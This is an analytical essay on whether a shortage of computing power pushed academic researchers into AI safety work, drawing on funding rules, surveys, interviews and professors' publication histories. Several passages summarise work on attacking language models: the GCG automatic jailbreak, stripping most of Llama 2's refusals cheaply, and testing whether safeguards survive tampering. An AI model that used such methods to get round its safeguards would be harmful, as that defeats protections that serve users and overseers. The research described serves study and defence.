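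AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period that London Economics studied. Eight training runs the size of Apertus's would have filled Isambard-AI for a year, so if many British groups had been waiting only for GPUs to start training large models, they would probably have overwhelmed the service quickly.

The access rules weaken this inference considerably. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call from the national research funder, UKRI, offers successful applicants up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, but no money. That is about one six-hundredth of the computing time used for the Apertus run. The call is meant for first-time users and for people testing their methods before a larger application. Around the end of 2025 the government listed three ways to apply and promised others for larger projects, so researchers with very large plans may not yet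 have had a way to apply.

Some of the larger opportunities also had conditions. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited "high-ambition" researchers to propose short projects, but only in priority areas. This raises the same problem as NAIRR's first call.

AIRR is only part of what British academics use. Salmon also describes a survey by another consultancy, Technopolis, in which national facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use. Almost half of all users, including those in industry, relied on local or private clusters. Technopolis warned that its survey probably over-represented people who already used the national machines. A study of AIRR's effect on research topics would therefore have to record each group's other hardware. Otherwise, it might count a group that was already well equipped as short of compute before AIRR opened.

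### Two American university clusters

American universities such as Harvard and the University of Chicago allocate compute very differently. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has its own cluster. Its rules, *Kempner Cluster Governance* (2024), let users run very large jobs when there is spare capacity. Many respondents to the April 2024 survey had no such option.

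Kempner students can use the cluster only for their own research. Students who use it for research that doesn't fit the institute's mission drop to the access level of unaffiliated students, according to the Kempner Institute (2024). A large amount of research from Kempner on how models learn would therefore reflect the institute's mission and admissions as much as what academics do when they have GPUs.

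However, the same rules allow a better comparison. Some Harvard students have full access to the cluster and others have less, perhaps sometimes within the same department. Students keep full access only while they hold an appointment at the institute, so a researcher could record their topics before, during and after it. If scarcity pushes people towards testing finished models, students should do less of this testing while they have full access and more afterwards. Students who join the institute will differ from those who don't, but comparing each student's work with their own earlier work would remove some of that difference.

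The University of Chicago's computer science department has a more ordinary machine, the *AI Cluster*, which had 158 GPUs as of May 2026: 92 A40s, 52 L40S and 14 H100s. Users must be involved in research with a member of the computer science faculty, a much looser condition than Harvard's.

If all 14 H100s worked together at 40% of their rated speed, they would take about 36 years to complete the 70-billion-parameter run. By Khandelwal and colleagues' most favourable estimates, the GPUs could train Pythia-6.9B in under three weeks, but only if nobody else in the department used them. A shared cluster of this kind makes fine-tuning, interpretability work and small training runs easier, but like most NAIRR awards it is too small to test whether a group would return to training large models.

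### Compute offered only for safety research

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offers academics free use of a cluster of 256 A100s and a team to support them. The Center's *Compute Cluster* describes the cluster as designed for research on the safety of machine learning systems. Researchers in other areas may qualify if they can justify their work's effect on safety. The Center now accepts new outside users only if they already have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

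The table compares the cluster with the other sources of compute. An A100-hour equals about a third of a GH200-hour in the table, because the A100 has a lower rated speed.

| Compute | GPU-hours | Share of the larger Apertus run |
|---|---|---|
| One UKRI award of this type | Up to 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Small Swiss grant | Up to 32,000 | 0.5% |
| Chicago's 14 H100s for a year | 123,000 | 2% |
| Large Swiss grant | Over 500,000 | Over 8% |
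| Center for AI Safety's 256 A100s for a year | 2.2 million | 12% |

The Center names 16 professors as examples of its users, from Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge, Tübingen, the Korean institute KAIST and other universities. If these 16 shared its computing power equally, each would have 16 A100s all year round, four times what a typical academic has. It probably has more users, with smaller shares. One of the 16 is an assistant professor at ETH Zurich, who could also apply for time on Alps.

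The best-known work done on the cluster is GCG, the automatic jailbreaking method described earlier. Other projects tested whether models behave ethically in text-based environments, built a lie detector for language models, and removed most of Llama 2's refusals for a few hundred dollars. More recently, *TamperBench* (2026), which tests whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning and tampering, ran its experiments there.

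The Center for AI Safety's reason for offering the cluster conflicts with the shortage explanation. The Center argues that running large models is so expensive that many researchers outside industry cannot do advanced safety research. According to its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, it hopes the GPUs will allow research that would otherwise be infeasible. An organisation that gives away compute has good reason to emphasise the need for it, but the argument is reasonable for attacks such as GCG that run on a group's own GPUs.

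A conditional offer can also make a shortage of compute push groups towards safety when it would not have done so alone. Suppose that a group slightly prefers some other project. Let *c* be the compute it already has, *g* the extra compute it can get only for safety, *v* the value of the research it can do with a given amount, and *d* the strength of its preference for the other project. It will choose safety if

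v(c + g) − v(c) > d

Suppose also that every doubling of compute is worth the same to a group. An offer of 16 A100s takes a group that has four to 20, which is 2.3 doublings. It takes a group that has 512 to 528, which is about 0.04 of a doubling. The first group may well change its plans, but the second will do so only if it hardly cares which project it does.

If both groups could spend the 16 GPUs on anything, the offer would add about the same value to either project and give neither group a reason to choose safety. The shift requires both a shortage of computing power and a condition that the GPUs be used for safety work. A funder that reserved the same cluster for climate models would draw the same groups towards climate research. If many groups entered safety this way, attributing their choice to compute alone or to funding alone would be misleading.

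The cluster has supported a few dozen research teams, far too few to explain a turn to safety that spans thousands of papers. The Center's selection rules also suggest that many users had chosen to work on safety before they got access. New outside users certainly had, since they need a safety grant before they can apply. Samuel Simko worked on *TamperBench* with compute that required safety research, but he was also the first author of a paper on making language models safer that the Swiss programme supported without such a requirement.

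### How to recognise relabelling

A group can also keep its project and change only the description. This reduces *d* in the formula above to little more than the effort of writing a new introduction, so even a modest amount of compute could make the change worthwhile. The Center's rule makes this possible, because researchers from other areas can qualify by explaining how their work affects safety.

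Two of the eight papers that the Center describes on its website apply machine learning to computer security, and many people would not call them AI safety. One proposes better ways to detect malicious Android apps, and the other provides a large collection of faulty source code for training systems that find software vulnerabilities. The papers show that the Center defines safety broadly, but they don't show that anyone misrepresented a project. The Center may consider defence against hackers part of AI safety, and the researchers may have described their work exactly as they always had.

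Comparing how the same project was described to different funders would provide better evidence. If a professor proposed experiments to the Center as work on preventing catastrophic misuse, and a month later proposed the same experiments to NAIRR as work on accuracy, the professor probably adopted the safety label in response to the Center's offer. Funders seldom publish these applications.

Published papers allow a rougher test for relabelling. A researcher could remove the titles, abstracts, introductions and acknowledgements from a set of papers and ask experts to classify the remaining methods and results. Their classifications would sometimes differ from the papers' own descriptions anyway, because the field's boundaries are vague. If relabelling occurred, they would differ more often for papers that used compute reserved for safety than for other safety papers.

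Following groups after their access ends would also help. A group that had only relabelled its work should continue the same experiments and drop the word "safety", while one that had changed subject should keep its new questions, perhaps with smaller experiments. Researchers could also compare groups that got in just before the Center restricted new applications with similar groups that applied too late.

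Unsuccessful applicants for safety grants could provide a larger sample. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that the Alignment Project, run by Britain's AISI, received more than 800 applications for its first 60 grants. The grants average £450,000, and the winning projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Much research in those fields needs few GPUs, so a shortage of them is unlikely to have attracted the applicants. If the applicants behind the more than 700 failed applications publish the proposed work as safety research anyway, they probably saw it that way when they applied. If they publish the same ideas as ordinary economics or learning theory, the money probably influenced their decision to call the work safety research.

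## What researchers say about their choice of topic

Some professors have explained in print why they chose their research topics. Interviewers have also come closer to asking about this than the hardware surveys, which had no questions on it. Most of the testimony comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

### Interviews during the arrival of ChatGPT

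For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. About 69% were academics and the rest were in industry. The team chose people from different career stages, places and research areas, and asked them to suggest others. Each interview took about an hour and began with a comparison of the field now and when the participant entered it. The team then sorted the remarks into themes. ChatGPT came out in the first month of interviews and GPT-4 in the fifth, so many participants were describing an upheaval as it happened.

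Many of those interviewed felt that building large systems was moving out of academics' reach. One feared that the field was creating an "upper class of AI", while most researchers would have to build on models they could not reproduce. Others expected clever people to find methods that needed less computing power. Participants at large technology companies also felt short of computing power, and one remarked that machine learning expands to fill whatever computing power is available. Gururaja and colleagues report themes without counting how many people held each view, so the interviews don't show how common the worry was.

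Most participants also doubted the scientific value of experiments on models that they could only query from outside. One industry researcher disagreed and compared these models to the Large Hadron Collider, which few organisations could build but many scientists use. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers and found the same dispute. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen gave up the idea of making another benchmark after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, because she saw testing the model as free product testing for the company. Sam Bowman, then a professor at New York University, recalled that colleagues frowned on studies mainly about GPT-3, a private product that researchers had to pay to use.

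These objections complicate the shortage explanation. Testing from outside was the cheapest way to work on the strongest models, yet for some time many academics considered it poor science. Something had to overcome their reluctance, perhaps a lack of alternatives, the models' growing importance or the example of colleagues. By December 2023, Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, saw almost nothing but prompting and evaluation at the EMNLP conference.

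### Research on flaws as part of a cycle

Interview participants described a pattern that Gururaja and colleagues call exploit and explore. After an influential paper, other researchers show that its method works on one task after another. These projects are quick and likely to succeed, but most participants considered them low-status. Eventually nobody is surprised when the method works on another task, and such papers become harder to publish. Researchers then turn to the method's weaknesses, including bias, its need for data and computing power, and the difficulty of explaining what it does. Some of this exploration leads to a new method, and the cycle starts again.

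This could happen without a shortage of compute. A researcher with 10,000 GPUs would also notice that the easy results had gone and that the flaws had become more interesting. One mid-career participant was happy to leave improving benchmark scores to graduate students. Research on BERT went through the cycle before the turn to safety began. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, cited the BERT paper, and the research on how BERT worked belongs to the second stage of the cycle.

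If the cycle, rather than the shortage, is the main reason academics turn to flaws, company researchers should turn to them too, which fits the large share of safety papers that Strauss and colleagues found at companies. Interest in flaws should also fall when a new method offers easy gains, whereas a shortage should keep pushing academics towards flaws for as long as the compute gap widens. Kostikova and colleagues found that the share of conference papers on limitations fell slightly after 2024. This fits the cycle better, but the fall is too small to be strong evidence.

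The cycle explains some parts of the safety turn better than others. Several participants saw prompting as low-status, first-stage work, and one called it pseudoscience. The same criticism would apply to a jailbreaking paper that tries a known attack on the latest chatbot. Interpretability fits the second stage much better.

A shortage of computing power could also speed up the cycle. The first stage of work on large language models included making them bigger, which only a few organisations could afford. Academics who could not take part may have moved on to studying flaws sooner than they otherwise would have. The interviews do not show whether the shortage or an ordinary loss of interest in easy results led them to change topic.

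Participants also mentioned convenience. Gururaja and colleagues describe a "software lottery", in which researchers favour methods that popular tools make easy. Some participants said that new students now needed a few weeks to get started, down from six months. A student who can load a finished model and get results within an hour has a good reason to study such models, even in a department with plenty of GPUs.

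### Advice to academics without large budgets

Three groups of academics published advice in 2023 for researchers who could not afford to train large models. If safety research were the obvious alternative, we would expect these groups to have recommended it.

The most direct is by Togelius and Yannakakis (2023), in *Choose Your Weapon*. They are professors at New York University and the University of Malta who specialise in AI for video games. They start from a laboratory with a few doctoral students and perhaps a few dozen GPUs, which is already more than most academics have, and offer 13 strategies:

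- giving up on high-impact research
- trying to train large models anyway
- testing ideas on toy problems
- adapting models that others have released
- analysing those models
- using reinforcement learning, which avoids the need for large datasets
- building small models
- working in a specialised field
- choosing problems that few people care about yet
- trying ideas that theory suggests should fail
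- doing research that companies avoid for the sake of their reputation
- founding a company
- collaborating with industry or moving there.

None of the 13 options mentions safety by name, but one of them, analysing released models, covers much of the same work. Togelius and Yannakakis suggest looking for the circuits inside a model or repeatedly finding ways to break it. They consider this work valuable to science and society but warn that it may not be the research readers want to do. Their advice comes very close to the shortage explanation, since it presents interpretability and jailbreaking as work an academic might accept for lack of anything better. But analysing models is only one option among many, and the two professors say they mostly follow a different one, specialising in games.

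Naomi Saphra and three colleagues are more optimistic in *First Tragedy, then Parse*. They compare the alarm over ChatGPT with the alarm in 2005, when a Google researcher showed that a translation system trained on over a trillion words, using more than a thousand processor cores, outperformed all earlier systems. Academics feared for their grants and students for their dissertations. Companies then led translation into English for several years, until an academic group with modest hardware won a major competition in 2013. Cheaper hardware and an efficient piece of software had allowed academics to catch up.

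Saphra and colleagues draw on this history to recommend that academics make use of improving hardware, work on problems where data is scarce, develop better measures of quality, test systems on concrete tasks, and design methods for hardware that does not exist yet. They mention interpretability only in the conclusion, in a list of neighbouring fields that also includes public policy. They acknowledge that the compute used for frontier models has grown much faster than hardware has improved, so the historical comparison may be too reassuring. But they explicitly tell small laboratories that there is no need to abandon their research direction.

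*Has It All Been Solved?* (Ignat, Jin and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 research areas with 45 directions. Its authors all belonged to one NLP laboratory at the University of Michigan, and many were students asking what to write a thesis on. They wanted topics that were affordable for a typical academic laboratory, did not depend on paid services, and lay outside the development of large language models. Six of the areas concern fundamental problems, such as reasoning, little-studied languages and how children learn to speak. Four are applications, including healthcare and education. The other four, grouped as "responsible NLP", cover ethics, interpretability, efficiency and the online environment.

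Two of those areas overlap with AI safety. The ethics area includes malicious uses of language models, and the interpretability area includes probing and attempts to reverse-engineer a network. The directions do not include jailbreaking, and the rule against paid services would have excluded attacks on commercial chatbots anyway. The laboratory therefore ruled out some of the cheapest safety research on principle.

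| Text | Options | Named as safety | Closest to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Choose Your Weapon* | 13 strategies | 0 | Analysing and breaking released models |
| *First Tragedy, then Parse* | 5 recommendations | 0 | Better measures of quality |
| *Has It All Been Solved?* | 14 areas | 0 | Ethics; interpretability |

By this count, four of the 32 options overlap with safety research, and none has safety in its name. The count is rough because a strategy such as founding a company is not comparable with a research area. Still, academics who thought hard in 2023 about what research they could do with limited computing power proposed many options outside safety. A shortage would explain why someone looked for a new topic, but these lists give little reason to expect that topic to be safety.

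This advice doesn't show that anyone followed it, and people tend to recommend what they know. Togelius and Yannakakis praise niches like their own, and the Michigan laboratory already worked on many of the areas in its list. That list had no area called AI safety, even though one of its two lead authors, Zhijing Jin, had fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which both fund work on AI risk.

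A more recent essay, *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (Raffel, 2026), questions why academics should measure themselves against companies at all. Raffel was responding to researchers, often students, who had heard from people in industry that their work was irrelevant. He doesn't recommend a particular subject, but argues that methods for small models help the many people who use them, and that academic research can be worthwhile without improving a company's product. He writes that academics work at a small scale because they can't afford to work at the frontier, not because they prefer it.

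Raffel adds that he has recently felt motivated to work on the risks of modern AI, partly because such work often runs against the interests of industry. He uses cost to explain the scale of academic research, but gives other reasons for his interest in risk. His wish to be independent of companies may be fairly common, though the usual explanations leave out this motive. In a 2022 survey of NLP researchers, 82% of the academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of the respondents from industry.

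### How many researchers believe the risks are serious

That survey is also the best evidence of what NLP researchers thought about catastrophic risk before ChatGPT. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022 and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They analysed answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who had done so. About 73% were academics. Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

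The true share could be lower or higher. Many respondents found the survey through Twitter, and Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the members of the field's professional association. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer a survey about controversies. But some who disagreed said they would have accepted a milder comparison than nuclear war.

If the 36% held for all 6,323 researchers who qualified, nearly 2,300 of them would have considered such a catastrophe plausible months before ChatGPT came out. There were probably enough worried academics for a large shift into safety research, but worry alone does not explain why most of the shift came later. Respondents could also consider a catastrophe plausible without thinking it likely or believing that NLP research could prevent it.

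The same survey supports the explanation based on existing skills. 31% of respondents said they had worked on interpretability and analysis in the previous three years, and 27% said they had worked on datasets and evaluation. Respondents could choose several fields, so these groups overlap. Many academics could therefore have moved into safety research by applying familiar methods to newer models.

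*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a later, broader survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in 2023. In one version of its question, 1,321 researchers estimated how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some people gave far higher figures than the rest, and even a small minority of researchers with such views could staff many university groups.

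In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 4.71, while academics and engineers averaged between 3.7 and 4. The groups differed more on whether human-level AI was too far away to worry about: safety researchers averaged 1.86 and the other two groups around 3. These differences would be expected if worried people choose safety research, but also if people become more worried after a few years of studying how models fail.

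The most alarming figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" here included financial losses above $100 billion, a far lower threshold than extinction or nuclear war. The three surveys cannot show how much concern has grown, because their questions and respondents differed.

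### Professors who describe a change of mind

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gives the clearest account of changing research topic out of concern about AI's risks. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explains that in 2019 he read a book about loss of control over AI. He understood the argument but continued his research on giving neural networks the ability to reason, because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away.

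When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was more impressed by what it could do, and GPT-4 seemed to reason better still. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence. During the winter and spring of 2023 he came to doubt whether his own research was good for humanity. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI agent controllable.

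Bengio does not mention having trouble paying for his earlier research. The order of events also fits well with the explanation that he changed topic out of concern about risk, because the argument had been available to him for years and a jump in capability made him act on it. ChatGPT influenced this choice too, but as evidence about risk rather than as a fashionable subject.

Bowman had similar reasons, though he reached them earlier. He used to check the results that teams submitted to a public NLP benchmark, and he told Quanta Magazine that more and more of the winning entries were old or simple ideas applied on a larger scale. He concluded that systems would become powerful without any new breakthrough and that the stakes would rise. He then started an alignment research group at New York University. Compute matters in this account because of what it allowed companies to build, and Bowman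 does not describe a lack of it as a reason for changing his research.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that interest in alignment surged from 2020 because the methods were useful for getting language models to do what people wanted, and that most newcomers did not take the risk of extinction seriously. For a time, students wanted to work on alignment while their professors told them it was a waste of effort. Established professors began to tell him that they were frightened only in 2021, and more strongly in 2022.

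Krueger had argued for years that AI could cause extinction, and people who shared his fears were more likely to approach him, so he may overestimate how much opinion changed. His account of the earlier period is more persuasive because it goes against what he would have liked to report. If he is right, concern about catastrophe came too late to explain the first growth of alignment research, but it could have contributed to the turn after 2022.

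Other academics describe motives that have little to do with fear or cost. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, writes on his blog that he followed a former student, Paul Christiano, in trying to bring complexity theory into AI safety. Complexity theory studies how hard problems are for computers to solve, and most of it needs no GPUs. Christiano took a doctorate in quantum computing before he moved to AI safety full-time. A shortage of GPUs is unlikely to be why either of them changed direction.

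Money and students also had an influence, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) in *Mechanistic?*. They describe two communities that study the internal workings of language models. NLP researchers had done so since about 2016 and held their first dedicated workshop in 2018. A separate group, many of them worried about AI risk, later built a field called mechanistic interpretability, often without much contact with the first group. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer field's finances and social life gave NLP researchers a reason to adopt its name.

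Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Saphra's joking summary of the field's attractions: advisers for students, recipients for funders, and free pizza. The joke describes researchers relabelling their work more than changing it. Saphra also told Transformer that safety had become extremely popular in computer science departments, which had no trouble finding students for it. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. A professor with no strong views on risk might still take up safety because the best applicants want to study it.

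### Researchers who mention cost or access

Academics say that cost changed what they could work on. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale University, told Quanta Magazine that after ChatGPT, whole categories of natural language processing research were no longer interesting, or no longer practical, for academics. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, recalled that a week after the release, everyone at a conference was asking what was left to work on. The respondent to Gelles and colleagues, quoted earlier, also chose projects that avoided such obstacles.

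McCoy's remark gives two reasons why a subject may stop being worth studying. It may be impractical because academics cannot afford to compete, or uninteresting because a company's chatbot has already solved the problem. More GPUs for academics would not make a solved problem interesting again. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, faced this second difficulty with GPT-3, which seemed able to reproduce in a month what had taken one of his doctoral students five years. Much of the distress in the interviews with Quanta Magazine is about solved problems, though it is easily mistaken for distress about hardware.

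Beltagy gives the best example of a better-equipped group, Ai2, which had more resources than most academic laboratories. After ChatGPT came out, its researchers began looking for ways to build such models from scratch, and they released the OLMo models in 2024. This fits the shortage explanation, under which groups with enough computing power to train models would do so. But Ai2 is an institute with its own engineers and goals, and Beltagy does not suggest that his colleagues would have turned to safety if they had lacked those resources.

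A shortage of computing power can make even testing difficult. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria thinks that language models lowered the barrier to research, because people can learn a lot by prodding a model without knowing its architecture in detail, but also raised it, because prodding the models properly requires a great deal of computing power. The shortage therefore gives academics in his position a reason to do less of this research.

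Others respond to poor access by leaving universities. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models, and that work without access to those models can feel less relevant. But some company employees report having little more access than academics do, according to the same article.

In all these accounts, cost explains why people dropped a subject, worked on a smaller scale or considered a job in industry. None of the researchers says they took up safety because they could not afford something else. Togelius and Yannakakis come closest by suggesting that others might analyse and break models, but they offer this as advice and not as a description of what they did.

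### How far to trust the reasons people give

Few professors would want to say that they chose a topic because they could not afford the computing power for their first choice, so the absence of such statements is weaker evidence than it looks. Worry about humanity sounds better in an interview or a grant application. Bengio warns that researchers like to see their work as good and that self-serving bias affects people on both sides of the argument about risk, including him.

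The more respectable answer has also changed over time. Saphra said academics used to be as suspicious of the AI risk community as people are of someone recruiting for a religion, and Krueger remembers researchers who only hinted at their fears to see how others would react. A professor who worried about extinction in 2018 had good reason to talk about reliability instead. By the mid-2020s, some funders and students were looking for professors who shared their concern. Some of the apparent growth in conviction may therefore be a greater willingness to admit it, and some may be exaggeration.

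A researcher's honest answer about why she chose a topic can be incomplete, because it depends on which alternative she has in mind. Suppose a professor would most like to study training methods for large models, then jailbreaking, then grammar. She cannot afford the first, so she studies jailbreaking. She will say that jailbreaking matters more for safety if asked why she does not work on grammar, and that she has no GPUs if asked why she does not train models. Both answers are true, and she would not be studying jailbreaking without both reasons. Most interviewers ask only why a person chose the subject, so they are likely to hear the first answer.

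A shortage can influence people who never notice it. A student who started a doctorate in 2023 in a department where nobody trained large models may not have considered training one, and would then not remember giving anything up. In the same way, fashion can influence people who believe they are following their own interests, although some recognise it. Rogers recalled that as a young postdoctoral researcher she simply accepted that her group would work on BERT because everyone else was doing so.

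The most useful witnesses are hard to find. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only researchers with at least three publications in language or speech research, and they acknowledge that their sample represents people who succeeded and stayed. Their academic participants all worked at universities with a high research output, where the shortage may be milder than elsewhere. Someone who left a university to train large models would be a strong witness for the shortage explanation, but would not count as an academic in such a study. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin told Quanta Magazine about a student who considered dropping out because the real action seemed to be in industry, but who decided to stay.

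Quanta Magazine included some researchers who had left academia. Bowman now works at Anthropic. Julian Michael, who led the 2022 survey as a doctoral student, was running a safety and alignment laboratory at the company Scale AI when he gave his interview. He said that he had lost interest in NLP benchmarks once success came to depend on making models bigger, and that he now considers himself an alignment researcher. Both men kept their interest in safety after moving to companies. Researchers who leave academia evidently include people who care about safety as well as people who want to train larger models, though these moves do not show what either man would have studied at a university with unlimited GPUs.

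## Research groups traced from before 2022 to now

Publication lists show what professors were working on before anyone asked them why, so they avoid some of the problems with testimony. Four American professors came to language model safety from different fields. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University had studied how to fool and protect image classifiers, and David Bau of Northeastern University had studied the internal workings of image networks. Prateek Mittal of Princeton came from computer security, and Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland came from applied mathematics.

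These four are useful cases because they are prominent and have different backgrounds, but they are not a representative sample. All four now work on AI safety or what universities call trustworthy AI, so their histories leave out people with the same skills who moved into robotics or medicine. They also work at universities with good resources, where any shortage of compute was probably milder than elsewhere. The shortage explanation makes its clearest prediction about people who made their names building large language models, and none of these four did. Even if four groups chosen at random had all brought their skills with them, the true share in the field could be as low as about 40%.

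### From image classifiers to chatbots

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. For about a decade before ChatGPT, researchers had known that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong label. They call a classifier *f* robust at an image *x* if its answer stays the same under every sufficiently small change δ:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ of size at most ε

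Here ε is the largest change that the researcher allows. Some groups searched for changes within this limit that alter a classifier's answer, and others trained classifiers to resist them. A smaller number tried to prove that no such change exists. Kolter is in this last group, and SCAI's *Zico KOLTER* (2025), a conference profile, credits him with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness.

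With a chatbot, *x* is a request, and the failure is a reply that the developer trained the model not to give. Researchers still ask whether a small change to the input can make the model fail, as they did with classifiers. People who had worked on classifiers already knew how to search a huge number of possible inputs efficiently. They also knew that a defence that stops earlier attacks may fail against an attacker who has studied it.

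Some of the robustness researchers' knowledge was less useful for chatbots. A prompt has no obvious equivalent of ε, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel's brightness can. Somebody also has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, which is harder than checking whether a classifier's label has changed. Both differences make guarantees harder to state and prove for chatbots than for classifiers. Methods of searching for failures were easier to adapt, which may be one reason these researchers' early work on chatbots included so many attacks.

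### Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon

Kolter changed subject several times before language models became prominent. His publication list begins in 2003. He published papers on detecting malicious programs in 2004 and 2006, then worked on a four-legged robot at Stanford. Between 2010 and 2016, about half of his papers dealt with energy, including wind turbines, household electricity use and the power demand of steel plants. An old Carnegie Mellon University profile, which features a 2017 paper, still lists sustainable energy as his focus.

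Papers on robustness appear on Kolter's list in 2018. The table counts papers whose titles concern attacks on models, defences against those attacks or proofs of robustness. Classifying borderline titles differently could change the count for some years by one or two.

| Year | Papers listed | On robustness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2018 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 2019 | 15 | 4 | 27% |
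| 2020 | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| 2021 | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| 2022 | 16 | 3 | 19% |

None of the titles up to 2022 concerns the safety of language models. In summer 2023, Kolter and three colleagues published GCG, an automatic jailbreaking method. One of them, Matt Fredrikson, had found weaknesses in image classifiers in 2020. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* describes the two methods as similar, so the target had changed much more than the method. Fredrikson said the team had not set out to attack commercial chatbots. They started with a model that Meta had released openly and only later tried ChatGPT.

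The record is not continuous, however. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) joked that he had worked on such attacks for a long time and "thought I was finally out" before being pulled back in. The falling share of robustness papers in 2022 fits this account. His skills explain why he could move so quickly, but he seems to have returned to the subject because chatbots arrived.

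In a biography from his time as an assistant professor, before he turned to language models, Kolter described much of his group's work as making deep learning safer, more robust and more explainable. He also acknowledged that the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence funded much of the group's research. Bosch, a German engineering company, has obvious reasons to want reliable classifiers, so its funding may also have encouraged the robustness work.

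#### Training models for safety research

Kolter's group has since begun pre-training its own language models. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters to test whether safer training text produces safer models. They used a classifier to score text for harmfulness, then had another model rewrite harmful passages with explanations and context. They turned the worst material into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and essays on why the behaviour is wrong.

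The team measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% for a model pre-trained on the raw text. Training on only the safest text raised it to 43.8%, perhaps because the model had never seen harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten passages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral essays lowered it to 20.0%. The rate fell to about 8% with warning tags in the training text and a method of generating replies that avoids text likely to be tagged.

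Nobody could have answered this question by testing a finished chatbot from outside. Fine-tuning was not enough either, because the rate was about 30% when Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only at that stage.

In a second study from the group, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safer material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. With the usual way of generating text, models that began with a period of safe text only were generally the most robust, but introducing the material from the start worked best with the method that avoids tagged text. Introducing the material earlier also meant using more of it, so the study only partly separates the effects of timing and quantity, although more material did not consistently make a model safer.

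One of these runs takes about 6.1 × 10^21 operations by the rule of six. Four A100s would need almost five months to complete it at the efficiency assumed earlier. The study covers three starting points, each with and without the tags, plus a model trained only on safe text. If the team trained all seven models separately, four A100s would need about two years and nine months.

Carnegie Mellon acquired a large cloud cluster through a partnership with Google, and it reserves up to 256 H100s for research on language models and other large models. These GPUs could complete one of the runs in about 17 hours and all seven in five days. It is unclear whether Kolter's students used this cluster, but they evidently had far more than four GPUs.

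This history counts against the idea that scarcity moved the group from training models to testing them. The group's list up to 2022 includes no project to build a large language model that it could have given up. The group began by attacking other people's models and later trained its own, while continuing to study safety. Alexander Robey took a similar path. He co-wrote the inexpensive jailbreaking study from the University of Pennsylvania described earlier, and later worked on both pre-training papers.

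This case still fits a milder version of the shortage explanation. Each of these runs used about a thousandth of the computing needed for the 70-billion-parameter model, so only companies were training models at the largest scale. But a group with four GPUs could have thought of the same experiments and been unable to run them. As with the security researchers in Zurich, compute seems to have affected which safety questions the group could study more than whether it studied safety.

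The group also still tests models from the outside. J. Zico Kolter's page on dblp, a catalogue of computer science publications, lists a 2025 paper on predicting the performance of black-box language models by asking them questions.

Kolter now heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and has unusually close ties to industry. He leads a four-person panel at OpenAI that can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. *Safety Pretraining* had authors with links to Gray Swan and to DatologyAI, another company. These connections give him good reasons to stay in safety, but his posts at OpenAI and Gray Swan came too late to explain why he took up robustness in 2018.

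### Prateek Mittal at Princeton

Mittal mainly studied internet security and privacy. The Blavatnik Awards page *Prateek Mittal*, which lists him as a finalist for a 2025 science prize, credits his work with helping to secure more than 350 million websites. It gives AI security as a second area of interest. He seems to have added language models to his earlier research rather than abandoned it for them.

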